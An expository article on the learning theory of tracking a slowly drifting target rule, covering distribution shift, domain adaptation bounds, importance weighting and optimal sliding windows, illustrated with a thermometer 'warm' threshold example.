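# Whether a learner can track a slowly changing mapping it observes only through its outputs

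## The problem, and what a learner may be allowed to see

In learning theory, the mathematical study of inference from examples, tracking is the problem of learning a rule that changes while the learner is learning it. The rule, or target mapping, turns an input into an output, such as an email into "spam" or "not spam", a photograph into a name, or a situation into a word. Such rules seldom stay fixed. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* lists spam, political sentiment and financial markets as examples, and *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) adds face recognition, since faces age. How well a learner can track the rule depends on how fast the rule changes and how much of the process the learner sees.

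In a small example of the problem, a sender reads a thermometer scaled from 0 to 1. The sender says "warm" when the temperature exceeds a threshold and "not warm" otherwise. The threshold moves a little each day, and a listener wants to know where it is now.

### A rule that stays put

Suppose first that the threshold never moves. The listener collects pairs of temperature and word, then chooses a guess at the rule, called a hypothesis, from a class of candidates, here every possible threshold between 0 and 1. A loss function scores the guess, and the simplest one gives 1 for a wrong word and 0 for a right one. The listener could bring the loss on past days to zero by memorising them, so the better measure is the average loss on future days, which *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) calls the true risk. A learner that does well on new cases is said to generalise.

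We assume that each temperature is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution, both during training and afterwards, which connects the old days to the new ones. The listener need not know this distribution. Under the standard criterion, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the error must be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples.

For a threshold, we can work out by hand how many examples the listener needs. Suppose the listener guesses that the threshold is the lowest temperature the sender has so far called "warm". This guess is wrong only for temperatures between the true threshold and the guess. Their total probability exceeds ε only if all n recorded temperatures missed the slice of probability ε just above the true threshold, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). So ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep the error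 at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error below 1% with 95% confidence, that is about 300 days.

Richer classes need more, and the usual measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of marking those points yes or no, some rule in the class produces exactly those marks. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter the single temperature 0.5, because a threshold at 0.4 makes it warm and one at 0.6 makes it not warm. They can't shatter two temperatures, because no threshold makes the lower one warm and the higher one not warm, so d = 1. If a sender said "mild" between two movable limits, the class would have d = 2.

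Theorists call a problem realizable when some rule in the class is exactly right. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that the best learner then needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor. The lower bound dates from 1989, but the general upper bounds remained slightly higher for decades. Hanneke matched the lower bound with a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data.

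In the agnostic case, the class may contain no correct rule, and the learner aims only to come within ε of the best one. The number of examples needed rises to about (d + log(1/δ))/ε². *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gives both figures. The usual explanation for the squared ε is noise. If the sender speaks almost at random over some range of temperatures, choosing between two thresholds amounts to finding out which way a coin is biased, and detecting a bias of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. At ε = 0.01 that is 10,000 tosses, compared with 100 if the number grew as 1/ε.

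Learning can take many examples even without noise. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that give every input one fixed label but lie outside the learner's class. The number of examples needed depends on the diameter of the class, which is the largest number of points on which two of its rules can disagree. If the diameter is a finite number K, about K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε examples suffice (ignoring logarithms and confidence terms), because a learner can memorise labels as well as fit a rule. If the diameter is infinite, an earlier theorem by Ben-David and Ruth Urner forces the 1/ε² rate. The listener faces this slower rate because two thresholds disagree on a whole strip of temperatures, which contains infinitely many points. So if "warm" really picks out some irregular patchwork of temperatures, learning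 from a perfectly consistent sender can still take as many examples as learning from a noisy one.

### What can change

The joint probability of an input x and an output y factors in two ways, as p(x)·p(y|x) and as p(y)·p(x|y). Distribution shift is any difference between the data a learner trains on and the data it is later tested on. Each of the standard kinds changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other factor in that product unchanged.

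| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the inputs | p(y\|x), the rule | Summer comes; the threshold stays where it was |
| Label shift | p(y), the label frequencies | p(x\|y) | Warm days become more common, but warm days and other days each keep their usual spread of temperatures |
| Concept shift, or drift | p(y\|x), the rule | p(x), the inputs | The weather is as before; the threshold moves |

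The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to recognize cats and dogs from photographs and is then shown only cartoons. The definition of a cat has not changed, but the learner has never seen a drawing of one. Label shift is easy to confuse with covariate shift. When the sender applies an exact threshold, a change in the frequency of warm days does not change the rule. When the link between input and label is uncertain, the best prediction changes even though the labels mean the same thing. For example, a cough is more likely to be due to influenza during an epidemic, although influenza is just as likely to cause a cough as before.

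Concept shift is the hardest of the three. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the two labels of a yes/no task swap, so what the learner knew now leads it to the wrong answer.

A theory of tracking therefore has to limit how much the mapping can change at each step. Hanneke and colleagues use a model in which the input distribution stays fixed while the target rule can change at each step. The drift rate Δ is an upper bound on the probability that two successive rules disagree on a random input. Mohri and Muñoz Medina point out that two threshold rules disagree exactly on the inputs between their thresholds. If temperatures are spread evenly over the scale, a threshold that moves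 by 0.01 of the scale each day has Δ = 0.01. Drift is measured in probability, so a threshold that moves across a range where no temperature ever falls has not drifted.

A moving target also changes the form of the guarantee. *Finite sample learning of moving targets* (Vertovec, Margellos and Prandini, 2024) bounds the error by ε₀ + ε, where the learner chooses ε and the target's movement determines ε₀, which is zero for a fixed target. The smallest achievable total depends on the drift rate Δ and the size of the class, measured by d. For correctly labelled examples, the tolerable Δ is of order ε²/d.

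The three kinds of shift are harder to tell apart in data than in their definitions. A listener who learned all winter, when no reading passed 0.4, has no evidence about what the sender would then have said at 0.8. If the sender calls 0.8 "not warm" in July, the listener cannot tell whether the rule has changed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when old and new inputs do not overlap. Their replacement pairs each old input with new inputs close to it and compares the labels across each pair. This makes the quantity measurable, but it requires an assumption about which inputs count as close.

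### Three grades of observation

So far the listener has seen both the thermometer and the word, but learners often see less. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.01 a day, and a listener who sees only the word keeps assuming it is 0.50.

| Day | Temperature | Threshold (hidden) | Input and correct output | Input and a verdict | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62, "warm" | 0.62; guesses "warm"; right | "warm" |
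| 2 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.31, "not warm" | 0.31; guesses "not warm"; right | "not warm" |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.52 | 0.515, "not warm" | 0.515; guesses "warm"; wrong | "not warm" |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.74, "warm" | 0.74; guesses "warm"; right | "warm" |

Only day 3 shows any sign of the drift, because its temperature fell between the old threshold and the new one. If temperatures are evenly spread, the chance of this was 2%. On the other days, a listener still using the old threshold for "warm" agrees with the sender completely. This is why slow drift is hard to notice even under the best observation conditions.

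**Input and correct output.** The listener sees the temperature and hears the word, so each day gives one point on that day's version of the sender's rule.

Under bandit feedback, the listener sees the temperature, guesses the word, and learns only whether the guess was right. With two possible words, this is as informative as seeing the correct word, as Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) note in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, because a wrong guess means the other word was right. If the sender chooses among "cold", "cool", "mild", "warm" and "hot", a wrong guess leaves four candidates. For k labels and a fixed rule, Filmus and colleagues proved that the best learner makes at most on the order of k times as many mistakes as it would if it saw the correct labels, and that for some classes of rules it does make that many. When the inputs are drawn at random, Hanneke (2026)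 finds a similar dependence in *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, where the number of examples needed grows with the total number of rival answers the learner has to exclude. A factor of k hardly matters for five words, but it could make learning impractical for a vocabulary of fifty thousand.

In the outputs-only case, the listener has no thermometer and hears only "warm" or "not warm" each day. If the listener knows that temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of "warm" days equals 1 minus the threshold, so a fall from 50% to 47% would put the threshold at 0.53. Without that knowledge, the same fall could mean cooler weather and an unmoved threshold. Even with it, a sender who used "warm" for temperatures *below* the midpoint would say it as often as one who used it for temperatures above. Identifiability is the question of whether the outputs single out one mapping, and more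 data of the same kind does not always settle it.

### Predicting the next output and knowing what it means

When the learner sees the inputs, predicting the output is nearly the same as knowing the rule. When the inputs are hidden, the learner can predict well without knowing the rule. For example, if a sender reports each day's temperature as a word, "warm" usually follows "warm" because weather persists. A listener who never sees the temperatures, and thinks the words describe the price of bread, can still guess tomorrow's word correctly most of the time.

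The theory of language learning has an exact version of this split. A learner receives an endless list of strings from an unknown language, which belongs to a known countable collection of infinite languages. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) reviews what is known about two goals, identification and generation. Identification means naming the right language from some point on, and it is impossible in general, even for the simple languages that a finite-state machine can recognise. Generation means producing, from some point on, only new strings that belong to the language. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that generation is possible for every such collection.

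This is because correct examples alone cannot distinguish a language from a larger one that contains it, as *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains. Suppose every example so far is an even number, and the candidates are "the even numbers" and "all whole numbers". Another even number would fit both, so it wouldn't help the learner choose between them. A learner that keeps producing new even numbers would be correct under both candidates.

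"From some point on" can mean after a very long time. For finite collections, Butoi and Cotterell report bounds that grow exponentially or faster for several simple classes. For context-free languages, which describe nested structure such as matching brackets, there is no computable bound. Letting the learner ask a limited number of yes/no questions about whether a string belongs to the language can sometimes cut the data it needs exponentially, so even a little feedback beyond the outputs can help a lot.

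Trained models show the same gap. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model given the true masses, velocities and relative positions recovered Newton's law every time.

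Their tests with the board game Othello suggest that such a model keeps about as much of the hidden state as the next move requires. Models that had learned from records of moves and then had to reconstruct the board often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit failure to the model's design. The original model cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with no information about which bins were neighbours. With continuous coordinates, and noise added during training to keep small errors from accumulating, the model fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. A model restricted to the most recent positions represented forces, as Newton had. On these orbits, good prediction was therefore compatible with several interpretations, including a correct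 one, and the built-in assumptions determined which one the model reached. Liu and colleagues call those assumptions minimal, and they are far weaker than writing in the law of gravity. Even so, the researchers tried the short window because they already knew that Newtonian motion depends only on the immediate past, and a listener who does not know what the sender is talking about has no comparable knowledge to draw on.

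## Training under one distribution and being tested under another

In domain adaptation, a learner has labelled examples from a training distribution but only unlabelled inputs from a test distribution, and the goal is low error on the test distribution. For example, a listener who learned the word "warm" from winter days, when they had both the temperature and the word, may have to apply it to summer days, when they have only the temperature.

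### The standard bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any rule h in the learner's class,

test error of h ≤ training error of h + D + λ.

The term D measures how much the inputs have changed, judged only by disagreements between rules in the class. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of test inputs, and D is the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. Ben-David and colleagues write D as half of the HΔH-divergence. The term λ concerns the labels. It is the lowest sum of training error and test error that any single rule in the class achieves, and h* is the rule that achieves it.

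The proof takes three steps:

1. Whenever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or h disagrees with h*. So the test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on test inputs.
2. On training inputs, h and h* disagree at nearly the same rate. The difference is at most D.
3. On training inputs, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So that rate is at most the training error of h plus the training error of h*.

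Adding these up gives the training error of h, plus D, plus the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

Two thresholds disagree only on the temperatures between them, so D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one interval of temperatures. If the old readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the new ones from 0.2 to 1, D is 0.2. A listener with a training error of 0.02 then has a test error of at most 0.22 + λ.

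The listener can estimate D from thermometer readings alone, but doing so adds a term to the error bound. This term shrinks as the number of readings grows, but with 10,000 readings from each distribution and 95% confidence, it is still about 0.19 for thresholds. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying which factors affect the error than for predicting the error itself.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightened a different part of the bound. Suppose the best rule in the class has an error of 0.1 and the two distributions are identical. Then λ is 0.2, and a learner who finds the best rule is guaranteed only an error of at most 0.3. Stavropoulos instead has the learner find a predictor that disagrees with each rule in the class about as often as that rule disagrees with the training labels. This removes the training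 error from the bound, leaving λ + D and a small estimation error. In the example, the guarantee falls to about 0.2. No method can avoid the λ term in the worst case.

### Why the listener cannot check the last term

Suppose temperatures are spread evenly over the scale both before and after the change, so D is zero, and the sender's old threshold was 0.5. If the threshold is still 0.5, λ is also zero. If it has moved to 0.7, λ is 0.2, the total error of the best single threshold for both periods, and a listener who keeps using 0.5 will be wrong on 20% of the new days. The new thermometer readings look the same in both cases, so the listener can't tell whether the threshold has moved.

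*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that the same trouble remains under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule does not. Its construction can be applied to the thermometer. Suppose the old thermometer displayed only odd hundredths (0.01, 0.03, up to 0.99) and the new one displays only even hundredths (0.02, 0.04, up to 1.00), all equally often. No strip of temperatures differs in probability between the two thermometers by more than 0.02, so D is tiny. The sender called every odd reading "not warm".

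There are now two possible senders. One says "not warm" to every reading, which makes λ zero. The other says "not warm" to odd readings and "warm" to even ones, which makes λ 0.98. Neither has changed its rule. The listener receives the same data from both, and whatever it guesses for the even readings, its error rates against the two senders add to 1. So it is wrong at least half the time for one of them.

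Few real senders alternate like this, and Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation plainly works in practice for people, animals and machines. Their theorem means that this success depends on an assumption about how old and new labels relate, which the learner cannot test with unlabelled data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* finds that even under stronger assumptions, where the labelling rule is the same in both periods and some rule from a small class fits the new task perfectly, guarantees need prohibitively large samples unless the learner has strong prior knowledge of the task.

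Letting the learner reject the task doesn't solve the problem either. Stavropoulos studies learners that may reject when they detect a shift, but must accept when the training and test inputs have the same distribution. If the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.7 while the weather stays the same, such a learner must accept.

Labels from the new distribution solve this problem, and the listener doesn't need many. By a standard concentration inequality, about 185 labelled days from that distribution are enough to measure the error of one fixed guess to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A learner with a few new labels and many old ones can train on a weighted mix of the two, and Ben-David and colleagues show how to choose the weights from D and the two sample sizes.

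Labels from both distributions also make it possible to tell which kind of shift caused the errors. Chen and Xia applied their measure of concept shift to a public contest in which thousands of entrants had struggled to predict the heat stability of enzymes from families missing from the training data. They trained a small network on 60 families, tested it on 120 others, and found that most of the difficulty came from a large change between families in how the features related to stability.

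### Reweighting the old examples

If the listener is willing to assume that the rule has not changed, there is a standard correction for a change in the inputs. Importance weighting counts each old example more heavily if its input is common in the new distribution and less heavily if it is rare. The weight of an input x is w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x). When we average the weighted loss over the old distribution, p_old cancels:

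Σ p_old(x) · w(x) · loss(x) = Σ p_new(x) · loss(x).

The weighted average on old data is therefore unbiased, meaning it averages out to the true error on new data over many repetitions. A single estimate can still be far off, for example if hot days, with readings of 0.8 or more, were rare in the old data but make up half of the new data.

| Reading | Share of old days | Share of new days | Weight | Expected number in 100 old days |
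|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 99% | 50% | 0.505 | 99 |
| 0.8 or above | 1% | 50% | 50 | 1 |

Suppose the sender's threshold is 0.84, the listener's guess is 0.80, and hot readings are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. The guess is wrong on one hot day in five, so its true error on new days is 10%. Each old day has a 0.2% chance of producing a reading that exposes the mistake. With 100 old days, there is an 82% chance that none does, which makes the estimated error zero. If exactly one does, its weight of 50 raises the estimate to 50%. The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate is far from 10%.

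A common diagnostic for this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative. For the 100 days in the table, it is 100²/2,525, or about 4. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, express it as a share of the sample and prove that this share can't rise when the inputs gain more features. It can fall very fast. If ten independent features each halve it, the effective sample size is about a thousandth of the actual sample size.

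*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) traced the problem to the average of w² over the old data. In one example, old and new inputs both follow a bell curve centred on zero, but the new curve is ten times as wide. In a sample of m old points, the one farthest from the centre gets a weight of order m^0.99, almost as much as the whole sample would have under equal weights. For bell curves, the average of w² is finite only if the ratio of the old spread to the new is more than about 0.71. In a two-dimensional experiment, reweighting worked quickly when this ratio was 0.75, but when it was 0.3 the error was still close to 50%, which is chance level, after 5,000 examples.

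One remedy is to cap the weights. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a mathematical justification for caps and for penalising large squared weights during training. But a cap brings back the bias the weights are meant to remove. If the listener caps the weights at 5, the estimated error in the example averages 1% instead of the true 10%. The weights are also hard to obtain. Lemberger and Panico recommend estimating the ratio of the two densities directly rather than estimating each density and dividing, because a small error in the denominator can produce a huge error in the ratio.

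Weighting fails where the old distribution does not overlap the new one, because p_old is zero there and the weight is undefined. In the earlier example, no winter reading passed 0.4. Suppose that 70% of summer readings do. Weighted winter data can estimate the error rate on the other 30% of days, but the error rate on the rest could be anything. Only an assumption about the rule can constrain it. If the listener knows that the sender uses a single threshold and once heard "warm" at 0.35, every higher reading must be "warm" too. But if the listener heard only "not warm" all winter, the threshold could be anywhere above the warmest reading. A listener who also has spring readings might extend the old rule to summer in smaller steps, an approach described in a later section.

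Even with overlap, reweighting can do harm. The impossibility paper by Ben-David and colleagues gives a pair of cases that can be restated with the thermometer. The sender says "warm" between 0.85 and 0.95 and "not warm" everywhere else, since readings above 0.95 are too hot to call warm. The listener considers only single thresholds, and on evenly spread readings the best of these is 0.85, with an error of 5%. During a later heat wave, every reading is above 0.95. A listener who keeps this threshold says "warm" every day and is always wrong, while one who reweights looks only at the hottest old days, says "not warm" and is always right. But if the sender has meanwhile started to call the hottest days "warm", the results are reversed, even though the data available beforehand are the same.

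### A fixed rule and inputs that shift without warning

So far the listener has trained once and then faced the new distribution without further help. Now suppose the sender reveals the right word after each guess. The rule never changes, but the distribution of weather occasionally shifts abruptly, and the listener isn't told when. How many mistakes can these shifts cause?

The answer lies between two older measures, the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension in effect counts questions asked all at once, such as which word goes with each of several temperatures. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of questions that can be asked one at a time, where each may depend on the earlier answers, such that every possible sequence of answers fits some rule.

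Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep asking questions whose answers are still open. Suppose the adversary first asks about 0.5. If the answer is "warm", the threshold is at or below 0.5 and the adversary asks about 0.25; if it is "not warm", the adversary asks about 0.75. Each answer leaves an interval of possible thresholds, and the adversary can always ask about its midpoint next. If there were only 1,024 possible thresholds, the Littlestone dimension would be 10.

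Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that this number, the Littlestone dimension, is also the fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee when an adversary picks every input. His algorithm keeps the rules that fit the answers so far and predicts the label that would leave the remaining rules with the larger Littlestone dimension. Each mistake then lowers the dimension by at least one.

Aberlé, Quinn and Saday (2026), in *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water*, connect the VC and Littlestone dimensions. They divide time into at most n epochs. At the start of each epoch, an adversary who has seen everything so far chooses a new distribution, and inputs come independently from it until the epoch ends. The epoch dimension ED_n counts questions posed in n batches, where each batch may depend on the answers to earlier ones and a single rule must fit all the answers. With one epoch, it equals the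 VC dimension. It grows with n and equals the Littlestone dimension once n is at least that large.

| Class of rules | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Epoch dimension, fixed rule | Same count if the rule may change every epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | infinite | n | n |
| Half-spaces with d measurements | d + 1 | infinite | dn + 1 | (d + 1)n |
| Any labelling of K situations | K | K | K | Kn |

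A half-space is a rule that computes a weighted sum of several measurements and labels a case "yes" if the sum is above a cutoff. With two measurements, such as temperature and humidity, the rule is a straight line across a chart. Different lines can give three suitably placed points every possible combination of labels, so the first epoch can contain three open questions. Once the listener knows the label of one point, no later epoch can contain more than two. Ten epochs can therefore contain at most 21 open questions, compared with 30 if the line could change every epoch.

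Aberlé and colleagues prove that the epoch dimension determines the number of mistakes up to a logarithmic factor. Over T rounds, an adversary can force every learner to make at least about 0.32 · min(T, ED_n) mistakes on average, even if the learner knows when each epoch begins. The adversary can do this by tossing a coin to pick the answer to each open question, so the learner gets each one wrong half the time when it first comes up. The constant is below one half because some questions may never come up in a short run.

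In the other direction, they give a learner that makes at most 12(1 + ln T) · ED_n mistakes on average without knowing when the shifts happen or how many there will be. It modifies Littlestone's algorithm to preserve as much epoch dimension as possible for later epochs. Because the shifts are unannounced, it starts a new copy of the modified algorithm every round and combines the copies with the fixed-share algorithm, which a later section explains.

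The constants leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. For thresholds with ten epochs of 100 days each, the upper bound is about 950 mistakes in 1,000 days, which guarantees very little. The bound falls to about 89 if someone announces the shifts. An adversary can force about 20 mistakes by always moving the weather into the range where the threshold could still be. This strategy also shows that the logarithm is needed for thresholds, because the number of mistakes it forces in each epoch is about half the logarithm of the epoch's length.

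A fixed rule makes the most difference when the learner can't infer one answer from another. Suppose a sender has an arbitrary word for each of 50 situations, and the situations that are common shift ten times. If the words never change, the listener has only 50 things to learn. If the sender may change the words at every shift, there are eleven epochs and up to 550 things to learn. For thresholds, the worst case is the same either way, since the adversary can always find a range of temperatures that the old answers don't settle. But if the threshold is fixed, the old answers remain true, so when winter returns the listener already knows what to call most of its days. If the sender has moved the threshold, the listener may have to learn them again.

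This advantage also depends on the learner's class of rules containing the fixed rule. If it doesn't, a change in the inputs can change which rule in the class fits best, as Aberlé and colleagues point out. For the sender who stops saying "warm" above 0.95, the best threshold for the heat wave is different from the best threshold for the whole year, although every answer the sender ever gave is still correct.

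## Following a drifting rule from correctly labelled examples

Now suppose the weather follows a fixed distribution but the sender's threshold moves. Each day the listener sees the temperature, guesses the word and then hears the right one. Each example helps locate the threshold only as it stood that day. The last few days provide too little evidence, but if the listener relies on the last few years, most of that evidence is out of date.

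In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) compare this learner to Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years, and ask how long someone can nap between short awakenings without losing touch with the world. In their model, an adversary picks the whole sequence of rules before the first input arrives, and successive rules may differ by at most the drift rate Δ. The results therefore don't cover a sender who changes the rule in response to the listener's guesses.

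### The best window

Helmbold and Long's learner uses a sliding window. It keeps the last m examples, forgets the rest, and predicts with whichever rule in its class disagrees with the fewest of them. Part of its error comes from old labels, and we can bound that part in three steps:

1. The rule of i days ago disagrees with today's on at most a share iΔ of inputs, because at worst the daily changes add up. The average over the window is about mΔ/2.
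2. So about m²Δ/2 of the m labels are out of date, meaning that today's sender would have used the other word. Today's rule disagrees with those labels and no others.
3. The rule that the learner picks disagrees with no more labels than today's rule does. The two rules can differ on an example only if one of them disagrees with its label, so they differ on at most about m²Δ examples, which is a share mΔ of the window.

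The rest of the error comes from having only m examples. Two rules that agree on the whole window can still differ on inputs that never came up. For a fixed rule this error is about d/m, where d is the VC dimension, and Helmbold and Long use an older theorem to show that the figure hardly changes if the two rules differ on a small share of the window instead of on none of it. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the total is

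error ≈ d/m + mΔ.

For the thermometer, d = 1. If the threshold moves by 0.0001 of the scale each day, three windows compare as follows.

| Window m | Too few examples, d/m | Old examples, mΔ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1 | 0.001 | about 0.10 |
| 100 days | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 days | 0.001 | 0.1 | about 0.10 |

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, at m = √(d/Δ), where each term is √(dΔ). For the listener to keep the error to about ε, the drift rate can therefore be at most about ε²/d.

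A short calculation makes this limit easy to remember. Learning a fixed rule to accuracy ε takes about d/ε examples, and the rule must not move by more than ε over that many examples. The drift per example can therefore be at most about ε divided by d/ε, which is ε²/d. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 100 examples and can tolerate a drift of about 0.001 per example.

### When no rule in the class is exactly right

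In the agnostic case, a fixed problem takes about d/ε² examples instead of d/ε, so a window of m examples leaves an error about √(d/m) above that of the best rule, instead of d/m. The error from old labels is still about mΔ. The two terms are equal at m = (d/Δ²)^(1/3), where each is (dΔ)^(1/3). The tolerable drift rate therefore falls to about ε³/d.

| | Some rule is exactly right | No rule need be right |
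|---|---|---|
| Error from m examples | d/m + mΔ | √(d/m) + mΔ |
| Best window | √(d/Δ) | (d/Δ²)^(1/3) |
| Smallest error | √(dΔ) | (dΔ)^(1/3) |
| Tolerable drift rate | ε²/d | ε³/d |
| For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 | 0.001, with a window of 100 | 0.0001, with a window of 1,000 |

For the thermometer with Δ = 0.0001, the best window grows from 100 days to about 460, and the error exceeds that of the best threshold by about 0.09 instead of 0.02.

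Random mistakes by the sender need not increase the error this much. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, studied a sender whose words come out wrong at random, with a probability that may vary from input to input but never exceeds some η below one half. The best achievable error above the unavoidable noise is then about √(dΔ/(1 − 2η)), ignoring logarithms. If the sender misspeaks on at most one day in ten, this is only about 12% more than with no noise. The increase is small because a wrong rule makes noticeably more errors than the true one wherever the two disagree, so a modest number of examples is enough to rule it out. The slower agnostic rate applies when no such gap exists, for example when the sender chooses almost at random near the threshold, or when the pattern of words fits no rule in the class.

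Agnostic results also cover cases where both the weather and the rule drift. The early ones measured this drift by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, which can exaggerate the problem. Suppose the listener records humidity too but considers only rules about temperature. If the air becomes much more humid while temperatures and words stay the same, the total variation distance can be close to its maximum even though nothing relevant has changed. Mohri and Muñoz Medina replaced it with the discrepancy, the largest change in the error rate of any rule in the class, which is zero in this example. Their bound has the same (dΔ)^(1/3) form, but Δ now measures only changes in these error rates.

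### Proving the limits

Helmbold and Long (1991) proved most of the realizable result in *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples*. They gave a general algorithm that tolerates drift up to a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). They also showed that no algorithm can tolerate more than a constant times ε²/d for half-spaces or for boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit on each measurement.

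*On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996; journal version 1997) bounds the tolerable drift rate in the agnostic case. A learner can tolerate a rate of order ε³/(d log(1/ε)), but in general no learner can tolerate more than order ε³/d.

That left a logarithmic gap between the proven upper and lower bounds. *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1999) removed it. In the realizable case, Long replaced the sliding-window rule with a more elaborate prediction strategy, which Hanneke and colleagues report is ready after about d/ε examples. In June 2026, Ma and colleagues still quoted √(dΔ) and (dΔ)^(1/3) as the optimal errors.

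Helmbold and Long explain their lower bound with the example of a water truck that drives slowly along a dusty road. The truck is either spraying or empty, each with probability one half. Every minute someone picks a random point on the road and asks whether it is wet. Points ahead of the truck are always dry. The first point picked behind the truck shows whether it is spraying. Until then, the learner can only guess whether points behind it are wet.

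In the thermometer example, suppose the sender has called every temperature "not warm" for years, so the threshold is at the top of the scale. A hidden coin toss then decides whether the threshold stays there or starts to move down by 0.0001 of the scale a day. After 100 days, a moving threshold would have crossed 1% of the scale. On average, about 0.5 readings would have landed in the part already crossed, so there is about a 60% chance that none did. In that case the listener has no evidence about the coin and will be wrong half the time if the next reading falls in that 1%. The chance of an error on that day is therefore at least 0.6 × 0.5 × 1%, or 0.3%, whatever method the listener uses. The window estimate for the same drift rate was 2%.

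With d trucks on d roads, each with its own coin, the trucks share the drift rate, and only one point in d lands on any given road. It then takes about √(d/Δ) steps for a point to expose a typical truck. By that time the trucks have passed a share √(dΔ) of all points, which is the error of the best window. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the examples contain no information about a truck until a point exposes it.

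A similar calculation gives the agnostic limit. Suppose there are d equally common situations, and in each the sender starts by choosing between two words at random, then slowly comes to prefer one. After t days the preference has grown to about tΔ. Detecting it takes about 1/(tΔ)² observations of the same situation, but the listener has only about t/d. The listener therefore can't detect the change until t is about (d/Δ²)^(1/3), and by then not knowing the preference adds about (dΔ)^(1/3) to its error rate.

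Keeping the rule fixed and letting only the input distribution drift doesn't make the worst case much easier. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) gives a general algorithm for tracking the rule when both change slowly. Its eventual error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, even compared with learners that know one of the two is fixed. For a fixed rule and exact labels, Barve and Long had shown that any rule that fits all past examples is good enough if the input distribution drifts at a rate of order ε²/(d log(1/ε)) or less.

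### The error floor

The listener's error falls toward zero over time if the rule is fixed, but under steady drift it stops falling once the window reaches its best length. After that, new examples replace old ones without adding to the useful total. Mohri and Muñoz Medina stress that a bound for a drifting problem should not be expected to go to zero as the sample grows.

The error floor also falls more slowly than the drift rate. The drift rate has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the floor in the realizable case, and to an eighth in the agnostic case.

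If the rule changes at a steady speed, a listener who can't slow the sender down can still reduce Δ, the change between one example and the next, by listening more often. Helmbold and Long apply this to a factory whose machines slowly go out of alignment. The manager has to decide how often to inspect a product, and inspecting a product may destroy it. If the thermometer's listener heard 100 labelled readings a day instead of one, Δ would fall from 0.0001 to 0.000001. The best window would be 1,000 readings, or ten days' worth, and the error would fall from about 0.02 to about 0.002.

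The floor on the error rate disappears if the drift dies away. Hanneke and colleagues prove that when the total drift grows more slowly than the number of days, some learner's expected number of mistakes does too, so its average error goes to zero. They also prove the converse for one simple class, straight lines through the centre of a circle, with inputs spread evenly around the edge. If a coin toss decides which way the line turns each day, no learner can predict the turn, so under steady drift the expected mistakes accumulate at a steady rate.

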